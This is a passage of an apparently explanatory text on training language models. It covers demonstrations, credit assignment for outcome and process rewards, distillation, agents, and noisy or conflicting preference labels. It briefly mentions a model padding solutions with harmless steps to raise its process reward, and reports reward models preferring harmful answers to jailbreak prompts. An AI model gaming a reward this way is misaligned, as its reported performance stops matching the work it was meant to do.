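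For example, suppose a question has two possible rules for which answers are correct. The true rule accepts 101 answers, the false rule accepts 100, and only one answer satisfies both. The demonstrator always gives that shared answer. For each rule, the trainer considers a policy that chooses evenly among the answers the rule accepts. The false rule's policy gives the demonstrated answer a probability of 1/100, and the true rule's policy gives it 1/101. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the false rule's policy, which is right only 1% of the time. More demonstrations of the same answer increase the false rule's advantage in likelihood.

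A language model would probably avoid this failure by copying the repeated answer, but copying isn't enough when the questions are new. In a second example from Joshi and colleagues, a policy fits every demonstration perfectly and still gets nearly all new questions wrong, because the likelihood is no higher for a policy that answers unseen questions correctly.

Their alternative is to learn which answers are correct, without modelling how demonstrators choose among them. The number of demonstrations needed is roughly the number of bits needed to identify the true rule, divided by the acceptable error rate. With a million candidate rules and an acceptable error rate of 5%, a few hundred demonstrations are enough, ignoring constants. The number of correct answers per question doesn't affect this result. The guarantee requires the true rule to be among the candidates.

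Trainers can also show the model several solutions to the same problem, which helps it distinguish what the solutions have in common from what varies. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), researchers trained copies of a model on its own correct solutions to 579 mathematics problems. Each copy saw each problem about eight times, but one saw the same solution every time while another saw a new one. The researchers then trained both on data that wasn't meant to teach mathematics. They conclude that repeating solutions makes what the model learns fragile, so it holds up only until the model is trained further.

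Demonstrators also make mistakes. If they choose the right answer only slightly more often than a wrong one, a model needs many demonstrations to tell which is right, just as it needs many judgments to settle a near-tie. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) shows that the problem is much easier if the model may give two answers and get credit for the better one. In the worst case, halving the acceptable error quadruples the number of demonstrations needed with one answer, but only doubles it with two.

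### Why pretraining comes first

The counting argument helps explain why reinforcement learning needs a capable model to start from. As the success rate falls, a reward provides less information, while a correct demonstration provides more information about how to succeed:

| Success rate | Bits from rewarding one attempt | Bits about being correct in one demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
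| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| One in a million | 0.00002 | 20 |

The totals differ even more. Ord roughly estimates that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, was trained on ten trillion tokens at about 3 bits each, or 30 trillion bits. Thinking Machines calculate that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, received rewards for 5.3 million answers, or at most 5.3 million bits. That is far too little to teach a model language and mathematics from scratch, but it can be plenty for choosing among things a pretrained model can already do, since 30 bits are enough to pick one option out of a billion. Morris and colleagues suggest that their models already had the knowledge to solve the problems and only had to change their style, for example by writing longer solutions.

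The bit count doesn't predict which models will improve, or by how much. By training up to four parameters, Kulkarni and colleagues raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B by at most 1.9 points, far less than they raised Qwen's. Qwen's developers had included pretraining data that improves its mathematics, which is why Thinking Machines used Llama for their main reinforcement learning experiments. A correct answer earns the same reward whether the model has learned something new or has started using an ability it already had, so counting bits can't distinguish between the two.

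## Which part of a long answer earned the reward?

A solution to a hard mathematics problem may be thousands of tokens long, and only a few of them may have determined whether it was correct. *Credit assignment* is working out which tokens, steps or actions were responsible for a reward. The problem hardly arises in SFT, but it becomes serious when the trainer has only an *outcome reward*, a single score for the finished answer.

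In SFT, every token has its own target and the model learns to copy all of the tokens, so nobody needs to work out which ones mattered.

With an outcome reward, a method such as GRPO multiplies the gradient of every token in an answer by the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces mistakes the model later corrected if the answer succeeded, and penalises correct steps that came before the error if it failed.

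### A thousand choices, one of which matters

Suppose an answer consists of L independent yes/no choices, and the policy picks yes for each with probability 1/2. Only one choice affects the reward, and the trainer doesn't know which one. The reward is 1 if that choice is yes and 0 if it is no. The baseline is 1/2, the policy's success rate.

The gradient of a choice's log-probability with respect to its own logit is +1/2 after a yes and −1/2 after a no. The advantage is +1/2 after a success and −1/2 after a failure. The push on the logit is the product of the two. For the decisive choice, the gradient and the advantage always have the same sign, so the push is +1/4 in every episode (one sampled and scored answer). For any other choice, their signs match only half the time, so the push is +1/4 or −1/4 at random.

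Over N episodes, the pushes on the decisive logit add up to N/4. The random pushes on each other logit mostly cancel, leaving a total of about √N/4 in either direction. Together, the L − 1 irrelevant logits move a distance of about √(N(L − 1))/4. This noise is as large as the signal when N = L − 1, so with 1,000 choices the signal takes about 1,000 episodes to match the noise.

Comparisons do about as well. When a trainer compares a success with a failure and subtracts one gradient from the other, any choice the two answers share cancels out. Only about half of the irrelevant choices then add noise, and about 500 comparisons, which use 1,000 answers, are enough.

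With a single demonstration, every choice, including the decisive one, gets a push of 1/2 towards what the demonstrator did. The policy also learns to copy the demonstrator's arbitrary picks on the other 999 choices, but this doesn't obscure the push on the decisive one.

The noise is harmless in this example because the irrelevant choices have no effect on the reward. But in a language model all the choices depend on the same parameters, so a random change to the probability of one token also changes the probabilities of others, and the trainer has to take smaller steps or average over more answers.

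### Predicting success along the way

The noise would disappear if the trainer knew the policy's chance of success at every point in the answer. This chance is called the *value*, written V. The credit for a token is the change in value when the policy adds it:

A_t = V_(t+1) − V_t

In the example, the value stays at 1/2 until the decisive choice, then jumps to 1 or 0 and stays there, so the decisive choice gets all the credit and the others get none. For any answer, the credits add up to R − V_0, the final reward minus the chance of success at the start. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *OPPO*, treat this total as fixed, so the only question is how to divide it among the tokens.

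Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses a second network, called the value network, to predict the final reward from the answer so far. Training reduces the squared difference between its predictions and the actual rewards. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) estimate that for a policy with seven billion parameters, the value network takes an extra 112 gigabytes of GPU memory, which doubles the total memory needed.

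The value network also makes systematic errors. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested one on competition mathematics, using the success rate of 256 fresh continuations from each step as the true value. The networks in their experiments explained 70% to 90% of the variance in the rewards, so they looked well trained by the standard measure. Yet when they sampled five possible next steps from the same point, the network picked the best one little more often than chance for most of training. These findings can both be true if most of the variance is between easy and hard problems, because a network can learn to recognise a hard problem without learning which of two next steps is better.

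The predictions also got worse further into a solution. The researchers suspect this is because early steps resemble ones the network has already seen, while later steps are more varied. Errors like these may explain why GRPO performs so well without a value network, since little is lost by dropping poor estimates of credit.

### Restarting from the middle

Most reinforcement learning environments don't let a trainer return to an arbitrary earlier point. With text, a trainer can do this by feeding the answer up to that point back to the model. VinePPO uses this to replace the value network. At the end of each reasoning step, it samples nine continuations from the current policy and estimates the value as the fraction that reach the right answer. Every token in a step gets the same credit, which is the estimated value after the step minus the estimated value before it.

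These estimates are right on average, no matter how few continuations the trainer samples, but they are noisy. If the true chance of success is 50%, nine continuations give an estimate with a standard error of about 17 percentage points. Most steps in the experiments hardly changed the chance of success, so much of the credit assigned to steps in any one solution must have been noise, which averages out only over many solutions.

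Even so, VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and three other methods, with two models and on two sets of mathematics problems. Each round of training took up to five times as long as with PPO for the 1.1-billion-parameter model, and up to twice as long for the seven-billion-parameter one. But VinePPO needed far fewer rounds, so it matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time for the small model and two thirds for the large one.

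The value of restarting depends on how many places the trainer restarts from. In the example with 1,000 choices, nine continuations at each choice would cut the number of episodes from about 1,000 to about 110. But each episode would then need 9,000 continuations, so the trainer would generate far more text in total. VinePPO reduces the number of continuations by restarting once per reasoning step instead of once per token.

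### Rewarding each step

A *process reward* scores each step of an answer. People can supply the scores by reading a worked solution and marking each step right or wrong. This catches solutions that reach the right answer despite a mistake in the middle, which an outcome reward would reinforce. But it takes a lot of human effort, and because the marks measure only correctness, a true statement that doesn't help solve the problem gets the same mark as the key step.

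Sampled continuations can replace the human markers who label each step. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, the system Math-Shepherd samples several continuations after each step and labels the step correct if enough of them reach the right answer. A later system, OmegaPRM, uses a divide-and-conquer search to reduce the number of continuations. The trainer then fits a *process reward model* to the labels, and this model can score new solutions without further sampling.

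The resulting labels depend on the model that writes the continuations. A strong model may repair a mistake, so the mistaken step gets a good label, while a weak model may fail after a sound step, which then gets a bad one. The process reward model adds errors of its own, and its scores go out of date as the policy changes.

How the trainer adds up the scores matters too. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that rewarding each step with the chance of success after it can favour the wrong policy. Suppose a model solves a problem in two steps, first choosing between two methods and then carrying one out. The safe method succeeds 90% of the time whatever the model does next. The better method always succeeds if the model carries it out properly, which it currently does only half the time.

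| | Chance after step 1 | Chance after step 2 | Sum of chances | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe method | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | +0.2 |
| Better method, done properly | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | +0.3 |

The last column assumes the model picks each method half the time, so its chance of success at the start is 0.7. Adding up the chances of success favours the safe method, because it counts a promising position again at every step. If we add up the changes in that chance instead, the intermediate values cancel and leave only the final result minus 0.7, which favours the better method. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding the change, which is the advantage of each step, always preserves the best policy. The advantages can come from a policy other than the one being trained.

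Padding a long solution can also increase its reward, if each harmless extra step earns a little. Zhang describes a method called PURE that values each point in a solution by the lowest reward among the remaining steps instead of the sum of their rewards, so harmless steps can't make up for a bad one.

### A teacher that scores every token

On-policy distillation gives feedback at every token by comparing the model with a stronger one. The model in training, called the student, writes an answer, and the stronger model, called the teacher, works out how likely it would have been to write each of the student's tokens at that point. The score for token y_t is

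log π_T(y_t | prompt and earlier tokens) − log π(y_t | prompt and earlier tokens)

where π_T is the teacher and π is the student. Suppose the student writes "therefore" with probability 0.2 and the teacher would have done so with probability 0.4. The score is log 2, or +0.69. If the student writes a minus sign with probability 0.5 where the teacher would have done so with probability 0.01, the score is −3.9. The trainer uses these scores in place of the advantage in a policy gradient. On average, this reduces the KL divergence between the student and the teacher.

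Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* uses chess to explain the method's appeal. A novice who watches a grandmaster sees excellent moves, but in positions the novice will rarely reach. SFT on a teacher's answers has the same weakness, because the student never sees how to continue from its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward is like playing whole games and being told only who won, while on-policy distillation is like having someone grade every move the novice plays.

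This method can greatly reduce the GPU time needed for training. McKay, in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models*, reports that a model reached 70% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, with 1,800 hours of GPU time instead of 17,920. But someone must first train a teacher that is good at the task. The student's loss is lowest when it behaves exactly like the teacher, so the scores alone don't train it to become better than the teacher.

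The teacher's scores also don't account for whether the final answer was right or whether earlier tokens had already determined the outcome, as Li and colleagues point out. A student can lose credit in a correct solution for writing "so" where the teacher would write "therefore", and gain credit for fluent algebra in a solution that went wrong ten lines earlier. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues write in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* that it is still unclear when the signal helps and when it does harm.

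OPPO, a method from Li and colleagues, turns token scores into estimates of value. It computes each token's probability with and without the correct answer in the prompt, and treats the ratio as evidence about whether the solution will succeed. A token's credit is the resulting change in the estimated chance of success, so the same evidence earns more credit when the outcome is still in doubt. Suppose the chance of success is 50% and the next token is twice as likely with the answer in the prompt. The odds of success double from 1:1 to 2:1, the chance rises to 67%, and the token earns 0.17. If the chance were already 99%, the same evidence would raise it only to 99.5%, and the token would earn 0.005.

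This takes one extra pass over each answer and no extra sampling. OPPO beat GRPO and two other methods by up to six percentage points on one competition benchmark, with larger gains on longer answers. The ratio should compare a token's probability in successful solutions with its probability in failed ones, but OPPO approximates the latter with the token's overall probability. This approximation is the method's weak point, and the error is largest when success and failure are about equally likely, which is also when the method assigns the most credit.

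### Influence is not the same as credit

Token credit can also come from the model's own attention, through which each token draws on earlier ones. In *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the paths that information takes from the question to the final answer, and give extra weight in training to the tokens that carry the most information. This adds only 2.2% to 4.5% to the training time.

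Researchers checked whether these tokens matter by blocking attention to a fifth of the tokens in solutions to school-level word problems and letting the model continue. Blocking the highest-ranked fifth changed the final answer 45.9% of the time, compared with 29.5% for a random fifth and 14.9% for the lowest-ranked.

So the method does find tokens that the model relies on, but many of them are line breaks, punctuation marks and repeated variable names. A line break may hold information that later tokens need, and blocking it then does damage. The policy would have written the line break anyway, though, so rewarding it teaches the policy nothing. Credit depends on what would have happened if the policy had chosen a different token, and hiding the chosen token doesn't measure this. The method still improved training on several reasoning tasks, perhaps because some influential tokens are also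 ones where the policy had a real choice.

### Do more scored tokens teach more?

*Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (Yao, Dou and Liu, 2026) shows that a teacher scoring 7,000 tokens provides far less than 7,000 times as much useful signal as one outcome reward.

One experiment trained a student model with 1.5 billion parameters on 64 of its own answers to a single mathematics question, using the teacher's scores for only the first part of each answer. The experiment varied the length of this part from 128 to 7,168 tokens. Accuracy on two competition tests improved as the part grew to 1,024 tokens, but lengthening it further added very little.

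The later tokens are as easy to learn from as the early ones, but the student learns much of the same thing from both. To test this, the researchers divided the first 4,096 tokens into four equal blocks and trained a separate copy of the student on each. Every copy closed about 92% of the gap between student and teacher on its own block, and 46.5% to 70.4% of the gap on the blocks it hadn't trained on.

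The experiment used a single question and a fixed set of answers, which probably exaggerated the repetition. But the researchers also tested the idea in ordinary training by cutting off each batch of answers at a random length, usually a short one. In mathematics, the student became slightly more accurate than with full-length answers, and each update took about 45% as much compute. In programming, it did about as well as with full-length answers, using around 60% as much compute.

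### Are outcome rewards really harder to learn from?

Jia and colleagues challenge the assumption behind all these remedies. They prove that, under certain conditions, learning from outcome rewards requires no more data than learning from process rewards, except for a factor that grows as a power of the answer's length. Any larger gap in practice would then come from the algorithms.

Their learner has a fixed dataset of n attempts, each with H steps and a total reward between 0 and 1. It considers a set of candidate functions that assign a reward to each step, and picks the one whose step rewards come closest to adding up to the observed totals. It then fills in the missing step rewards and runs any algorithm designed for process rewards. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the predicted reward of any policy is at most a constant times

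H^(3/2) × √( C log(|R| / δ) / n )

where |R| is the number of candidate functions. The number C measures coverage, but of single steps instead of whole answers. For every situation and action, one divides how often the policy in question would take that action in that situation by how often it occurs in the data, and C is the largest of these ratios.

Surprisingly, coverage of single steps is enough, even though the fitted function could be too high on one step and too low on another, with the errors cancelling in every total. Suppose the future depends only on the current situation, and many attempts pass through the same one. If the errors before that point varied between attempts, the errors after it would have to vary in the opposite way to cancel them. They can't, because what happens next doesn't depend on how the attempt got there. The errors can therefore cancel only if their sum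 before that point is the same in every attempt, and a constant error like this does no harm.

In the example with 1,000 choices, suppose the data comes from the original policy and the trainer is considering a policy that always says yes. If the situation includes only the number of the current choice, then C = 2, because the new policy says yes twice as often at each choice. Coverage of whole answers would be far worse, because the new policy always writes the same answer, which the original policy writes on average once in 2^1000 attempts.

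In this example, the number of answers needed also depends heavily on the algorithm. Success could depend on a yes or a no at any one of the 1,000 choices, so there are 2,000 possible explanations. Each new answer rules out about half of the remaining wrong ones, so a learner that checks them all has usually found the decisive choice after about 15 answers. The policy gradient needs about 1,000 because it doesn't do this search.

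A similar bound holds for comparisons if people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, but with an extra factor of V e^(2V), where V is the largest possible total reward. This factor is about 110,000 when V is 5, because large reward gaps are hard to measure from comparisons. Jia and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for DPO.

The coverage condition is much stricter for language models than it looks, because the situation is usually the entire text so far, and different openings never lead to the same situation. By the last token, covering every situation means covering every whole answer, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of DPO. The argument about cancelling errors is no longer convincing either, since it relies on different attempts reaching the same situation. The theorem may still be a useful guide if the model represents two derivations of the same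 equation as nearly the same situation, or if the policy stays so close to its starting point that C remains small.

The bound implies that the data needed grows with H³, where H is the number of steps, so it can still be very large. For 1,000 steps, H³ is a billion. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) calculate more exactly how much extra data outcome rewards require. With rewards of up to 1 per step, outcome rewards require an amount of data proportional to H⁴, while the known lower limit for process rewards is proportional to H³. No algorithm can avoid the extra factor of H in the worst case, even in a simple chain of two-way choices.

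These results assume that the total reward is the sum of the step rewards. Ren and Xie prove that the gap can become exponential if an attempt succeeds only when every step does. Suppose a combination lock has 30 two-way switches. A learner who tries random combinations and finds out only whether the lock opened needs hundreds of millions of attempts. If the learner also finds out which switches are right, one attempt is enough to work out the combination. A long proof is somewhat similar, since one invalid step makes the whole proof invalid. But a pretrained model doesn't choose its steps at random, and it can often go back and fix a mistake.

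Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study learners that collect their own data. They too find that outcome rewards are often enough, and that comparisons can replace them. But they also construct a two-step task in which the data needed to learn from outcome rewards grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward. With step rewards, it grows only with the square of that number. They also show that a learner that fits a reward model first and explores afterwards can get stuck, because it keeps collecting data that doesn't correct the model's mistakes.

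### When the answer is a day's work

An agent is a model that acts over many turns, for example by searching the web or running code, and reads the result of each action before choosing the next. Zhang reports that agents' transcripts routinely reach 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more. In one set of software repair tests, transcripts averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If the only reward is for the final outcome and the agent fails, a wrong tool call in the third turn gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of sensible actions after it.

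Zhang estimates that 100 turns make the signal-to-noise ratio about 100 times worse, but says later in the survey that no such rule holds in general. The effect depends on how the actions are related and how good the baseline is. In the example with independent choices, 100 times as many choices make the ratio 10 times worse for the same number of episodes, so the trainer needs 100 times as many episodes to restore it.

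Most of the remedies are harder to apply to agents. A trainer can't restart an agent partway through a task just by feeding back the text, because the agent's earlier actions may have changed a file, a database or a web page. Process rewards are also harder to define, since nobody can tell whether a search query was good before seeing the results. Some methods use a language model to read the finished transcript and judge what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. This avoids running the environment again, but the result is only that model's prediction.

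Restarting still works where the trainer can save and restore the environment. In *How Much, Then Where*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026) restore two points from an attempt, run four short continuations from each, and use the results to train a small value predictor. The predictor assigns credit to each action, and a teacher then divides that credit among the action's tokens. The method scored 2.2 to 4.2 percentage points higher than the next-best method on three simulated environments. It used 3.5 times as many interactions with the environment and took 1.25 times as long, but it still scored higher when the other method got the same amount of GPU time.

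Ma and colleagues also found that the usual loss gives too much weight to long actions because it averages over all the tokens in a batch. A six-token action with a credit of 0.6 contributes 3.6 to the total, while a more useful three-token action with a credit of 1.0 contributes 3. They correct this by averaging over each action's tokens first.

A trainer with only a text log may be unable to tell even whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang proves this with a simple construction. Suppose a log records many failures of a job, all with the same error message. The operator restarted the server half the time and cleared the cache the other half, and the job always worked afterwards. The operator chose the remedy by the colour of a status light, which the log doesn't mention.

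There are at least two explanations. Restarting might always work while clearing the cache works only when the light is green, which would make restarting better by 50 percentage points on average. Or clearing the cache might always work while restarting works only when the light is red, which would make restarting worse by 50 points. If the operator always cleared the cache on green and restarted on red, both explanations produce the same log, and no analysis of it can tell them apart, however long it is. Restoring the server to the same state and trying both remedies would distinguish them.

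The construction requires the choice of action to depend on something missing from the log. This is a real danger with records of human work or shortened transcripts. It is less of a problem when an agent picks its actions at random from probabilities that depend only on the recorded text, because the hidden state then can't influence the choice. In principle, we could estimate an action's average effect by comparing many attempts that share the same text up to that point, but hardly any two attempts still have the same text after 100,000 tokens.

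## What happens when the judgments are wrong or people disagree?

A model trained on a wrong reward learns the wrong lesson, even if the trainer knows exactly which token earned the reward. Researchers use the word "noise" for several different problems with judgments. One is random error, as when a judge prefers the summary that mentions the first date but clicks on the other one by mistake. Another is systematic bias, such as favouring longer summaries whatever they contain. A third is disagreement between careful judges, which can happen without either making a mistake if one cares most about completeness and the other about tone.

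Policy gradients add sampling variance even when every judgment is correct, as in the earlier example with answers A, B and C. Drawing more samples from the policy reduces this variance but does not correct for a biased judge.

### Wrong labels in supervised learning

Supervised learning tolerates random labeling errors well when the model only has to name the most likely class. Suppose 40% of the labels on pictures of handwritten digits are wrong, with the errors spread evenly over the nine other digits. Pictures of a 7 are then labeled "7" in 60% of cases and as each other digit in about 4.4%. A model that learns these frequencies still gives 7 as its best guess, although with less confidence than it should have.

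The model's best guess for a kind of picture changes only if a wrong label becomes more common than the right one. Random mistakes rarely cause this, but systematic errors can. For example, American annotators might read most European 1s as 7s, and collecting more of their labels would only make the model more confident in the wrong answer. A large network can also memorise individual wrong labels if it trains on them for long enough.

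Errors in demonstrations matter more because a language model usually samples its tokens instead of always picking the most likely one. If demonstrators make errors on 1% of tokens and the model learns to do the same, a 200-token answer has an 87% chance of containing at least one error.

### Flipped comparisons

Suppose people prefer A to B 90% of the time, and a fault in the data collection then flips 20% of the judgments at random. A wins a recorded comparison if a vote for A survives or a vote for B flips, which happens with probability

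0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

The fitted Bradley–Terry gap falls from log(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.2 to log(0.74 / 0.26) = 1.05. A still ranks above B, and would do so at any flip rate below 50%. But flips shrink large gaps proportionally more than small ones:

| True preference for A | Recorded preference | True gap | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

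This can change which policy looks best. Suppose a new policy gives slightly better answers than the old one on nine prompts out of ten (the 60% gap in the table) and a much worse answer on the tenth (the 99% gap). On average, the new policy is worse by 0.09 per prompt under the true gaps, but it looks better by 0.08 under the fitted gaps.

### A loss that cancels the flips

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) corrects for the flips when the trainer knows the flip rate ε. Its loss combines the DPO loss for the recorded order, with weight a, and the DPO loss for the opposite order, with weight b. Both weights can be calculated from ε.

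Suppose a judge preferred A. Write ℓ(A) for the DPO loss with A as the chosen answer, and ℓ(B) for the loss with B as the chosen answer. With probability 1 − ε the record is correct and the combined loss is aℓ(A) + bℓ(B). With probability ε the record is flipped and the combined loss is aℓ(B) + bℓ(A). The average is

[(1 − ε)a + εb] ℓ(A) + [(1 − ε)b + εa] ℓ(B)

With clean data the loss would be ℓ(A), so the first bracket must equal 1 and the second must equal 0. Solving these two equations gives the robust DPO (rDPO) loss:

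[ (1 − ε) ℓ(recorded order) − ε ℓ(opposite order) ] / (1 − 2ε)

This loss is unbiased, so its average over the random flips equals the clean loss for any policy. With ε = 0.2, the weights are 4/3 and −1/3. In the example where A wins 74% of recorded comparisons, the total weight on ℓ(A) is 0.74 × 4/3 − 0.26 × 1/3 = 0.9, which is the original preference.

The correction can't restore the information lost to the flips. Chowdhury and colleagues show that, for a simplified policy and data with good coverage, rDPO at a flip rate of ε needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as DPO needs with clean data. That is about 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%.

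The correction is also right only on average. If a pair has a single label, the negative term keeps lowering the loss without limit as the gap widens. A model flexible enough to fit each pair separately could therefore keep widening the gap on a mislabeled pair, so something else must limit how far the policy moves, and the theory assumes such a limit.

An older method, conservative DPO (cDPO), adds the loss for the opposite label instead of subtracting it. This keeps the policy from fitting any one label too strongly, but it shrinks the fitted gap further, from 1.05 to 0.59 in the example.

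Chowdhury and colleagues tested these losses on a model that wrote positive film reviews, after flipping 40% of 10,000 comparisons. The reviews averaged a reward of 0.99 with rDPO, the same as with DPO on clean data. On the flipped data, the average was 0.88 with DPO and 0.83 with cDPO. The test favoured rDPO because the researchers knew the flip rate and had removed near-ties from the data. Developers don't know the flip rate of real data, so they have to tune their estimate by checking results on held-out comparisons.

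### Working out which labels are wrong

rDPO treats every comparison alike, while newer methods try to correct individual labels. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, treat each label as possibly correct, flipped or a tie. Their method compares the policy's current preference on a pair with the recorded label, and mixes three losses accordingly. One reinforces the label, one reverses it, and one discourages a large gap in either direction.

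*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each comparison a weight from 0 to 1. At 1 the label counts fully, at ½ it has no effect, and at 0 it counts in reverse. The method, RW-DPO, starts with ordinary DPO, then alternates between lowering the weights of labels that the policy strongly contradicts and training the policy with the new weights.

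They compared the methods on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and about 20,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback. The table gives each policy's win rate in percent against a policy trained with DPO on the unflipped labels, so 50 means equally good. rDPO and cDPO received the true flip rate:

| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
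| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

PLC-DPO and RW-DPO recovered all the performance that DPO lost to flipped labels, but probably not by identifying those labels. The share of PLC-DPO's correction that fell on flipped pairs was no higher than chance. RW-DPO did better than chance, but it flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11–13% of the others. Both methods also beat DPO when the researchers flipped no labels. This may be because the original labels already contained errors, or because treating every label as slightly uncertain helps DPO in general. The win rates came from a reward model's judgments, so they don't establish that people would prefer these policies.

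No method could have found all the flipped labels. Luo and colleagues prove that even if a trainer knows the true reward gap d for a pair, and the label has a 50% chance of having been flipped, the best possible guess about whether it was flipped is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|). If A is preferred 90% of the time, that probability is 10%, because a vote for B may be a flipped vote for A or one of the 10% of real votes for B. Identifying every flip in a dataset of 20,000 comparisons would require reward gaps of about 10, which correspond to nearly unanimous preferences.

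A second judgment adds information that reweighting can't. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had a language model label all the comparisons and trained a reward model on those labels. People then checked comparisons where the reward model's scores suggested a mistake, and the researchers repeated the process with the corrected labels. On dialogue and Reddit summaries, the method matched the accuracy of fully human labels with 6–7% of the human effort.

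### Errors with a pattern

Methods designed for randomly flipped labels can fail when the flips follow a pattern. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) flipped comparisons according to the length of the answers, which created a false preference for short ones. When they flipped at least 20% of the labels this way, Dr. DPO, which was built to resist noise, did worse than plain DPO. Their own method held up better. It changes the policy slightly in a direction that narrows the average reward gap, and gives less weight to the pairs whose gap shrinks most.

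Luo and colleagues ran simulations that help explain why patterned errors are hard to correct. They measured the angle between the true and fitted preference directions, which shows whether the model values the right features in the right proportions. When label flips depended on an irrelevant feature, the error by this measure was 0.591 for DPO and 0.566 for RW-DPO, compared with 0.153 for a fit to the correct labels. RW-DPO mostly corrected the size of the rewards. If judges consistently favour an irrelevant feature, a model trained on their labels will tend to reproduce their mistakes, so its predictions are a poor guide to which labels are wrong.

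### How often do people agree?

The people who labelled training data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and a separate group of labellers agreed 77% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues found 72% agreement for summaries. Anthropic reported in 2022 that its researchers agreed with its crowdworkers on only about 63% of dialogue comparisons, but that figure isn't directly comparable with the others because it measures agreement between two very different groups.

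An agreement rate doesn't show how much of the disagreement is error. If all judges have the same preferences and make independent mistakes, 72% agreement means that each judge picks the better answer about 83% of the time, since 0.83² + 0.17² is about 0.72. But if nobody makes mistakes and 17% of people prefer the less popular answer in each pair, two randomly chosen judges also agree about 72% of the time. Asking the same judges again after they have forgotten their first answers would distinguish these explanations, because answers that were random mistakes would often change, while answers that reflected taste would mostly stay the same.

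Some apparent noise comes from judges applying different criteria. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, used Anthropic's dialogue data, in which some judges chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They trained reward models that give each answer a range of scores, which is wide where judgments conflict. The text of the answer explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data, 77% on the harmlessness data, and only 53% on the two combined.

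The size of this effect depends on the model, since another version gave 63%, 53% and 41%. These judges also had different instructions, so the figures don't show how much tastes differ among people following the same instructions. It remains uncertain how much of the disagreement in ordinary preference data comes from error and how much from taste.

### One reward for two groups

A standard reward model has no information about who made each judgment, so it gives one score to an answer that different people value differently. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Low-income students benefit greatly from hearing about the Pell Grant, a US government grant they may qualify for, while richer students would slightly prefer other content.

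Suppose 80% of users are richer students, who lose 1 unit of value from reading about the grant, and 20% are low-income students, who gain 10. Mentioning the grant is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units on average. But 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out, and a comparison doesn't record how much the choice matters to the person making it, so the reward model learns to score answers without it higher.

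Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned reward ranks answers by *Borda count*, an answer's average chance of winning against the others. With more than two answers, this ranking can differ from a majority vote. The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair compared equally often, and a model that can give any reward to any answer.

For example, answer A contains only essay advice, B adds a line about the grant, and C covers only the grant. Richer students, now 60% of users, rank them A, B, C, while low-income students rank them B, C, A.

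| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest reward, although 60% of users prefer A to B. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards are about 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C, which predict that users prefer B to A 58% of the time. B is arguably a fair compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But if the trainer had collected only comparisons of A and B, A would have received the higher reward.

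The richer students could also change the result by lying. If they all claimed to prefer C to B, the averages would be 60% for A, 40% for B and 50% for C, and A would get the highest reward. Borda count is an old voting rule known to be vulnerable to this kind of misreporting.

Preference learning ranks answers by their average value if the differences between people affect every answer in the same random way. No method can always produce this ranking from anonymous comparisons. Averaging honest numerical scores can if everyone uses the same scale, but it gives people with extreme preferences more influence.

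Learning a range of scores for each answer lets the trainer see the conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A standard model trained on both kinds of dialogue judgment preferred the harmful answer to the safe one 25.1% of the time. A model that learned a range, and ranked answers by a score near the bottom of it, preferred the harmful answer 13.4% of the time. It was slightly less accurate at judging helpfulness, at 66.2% compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

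### Programs that mark right answers wrong

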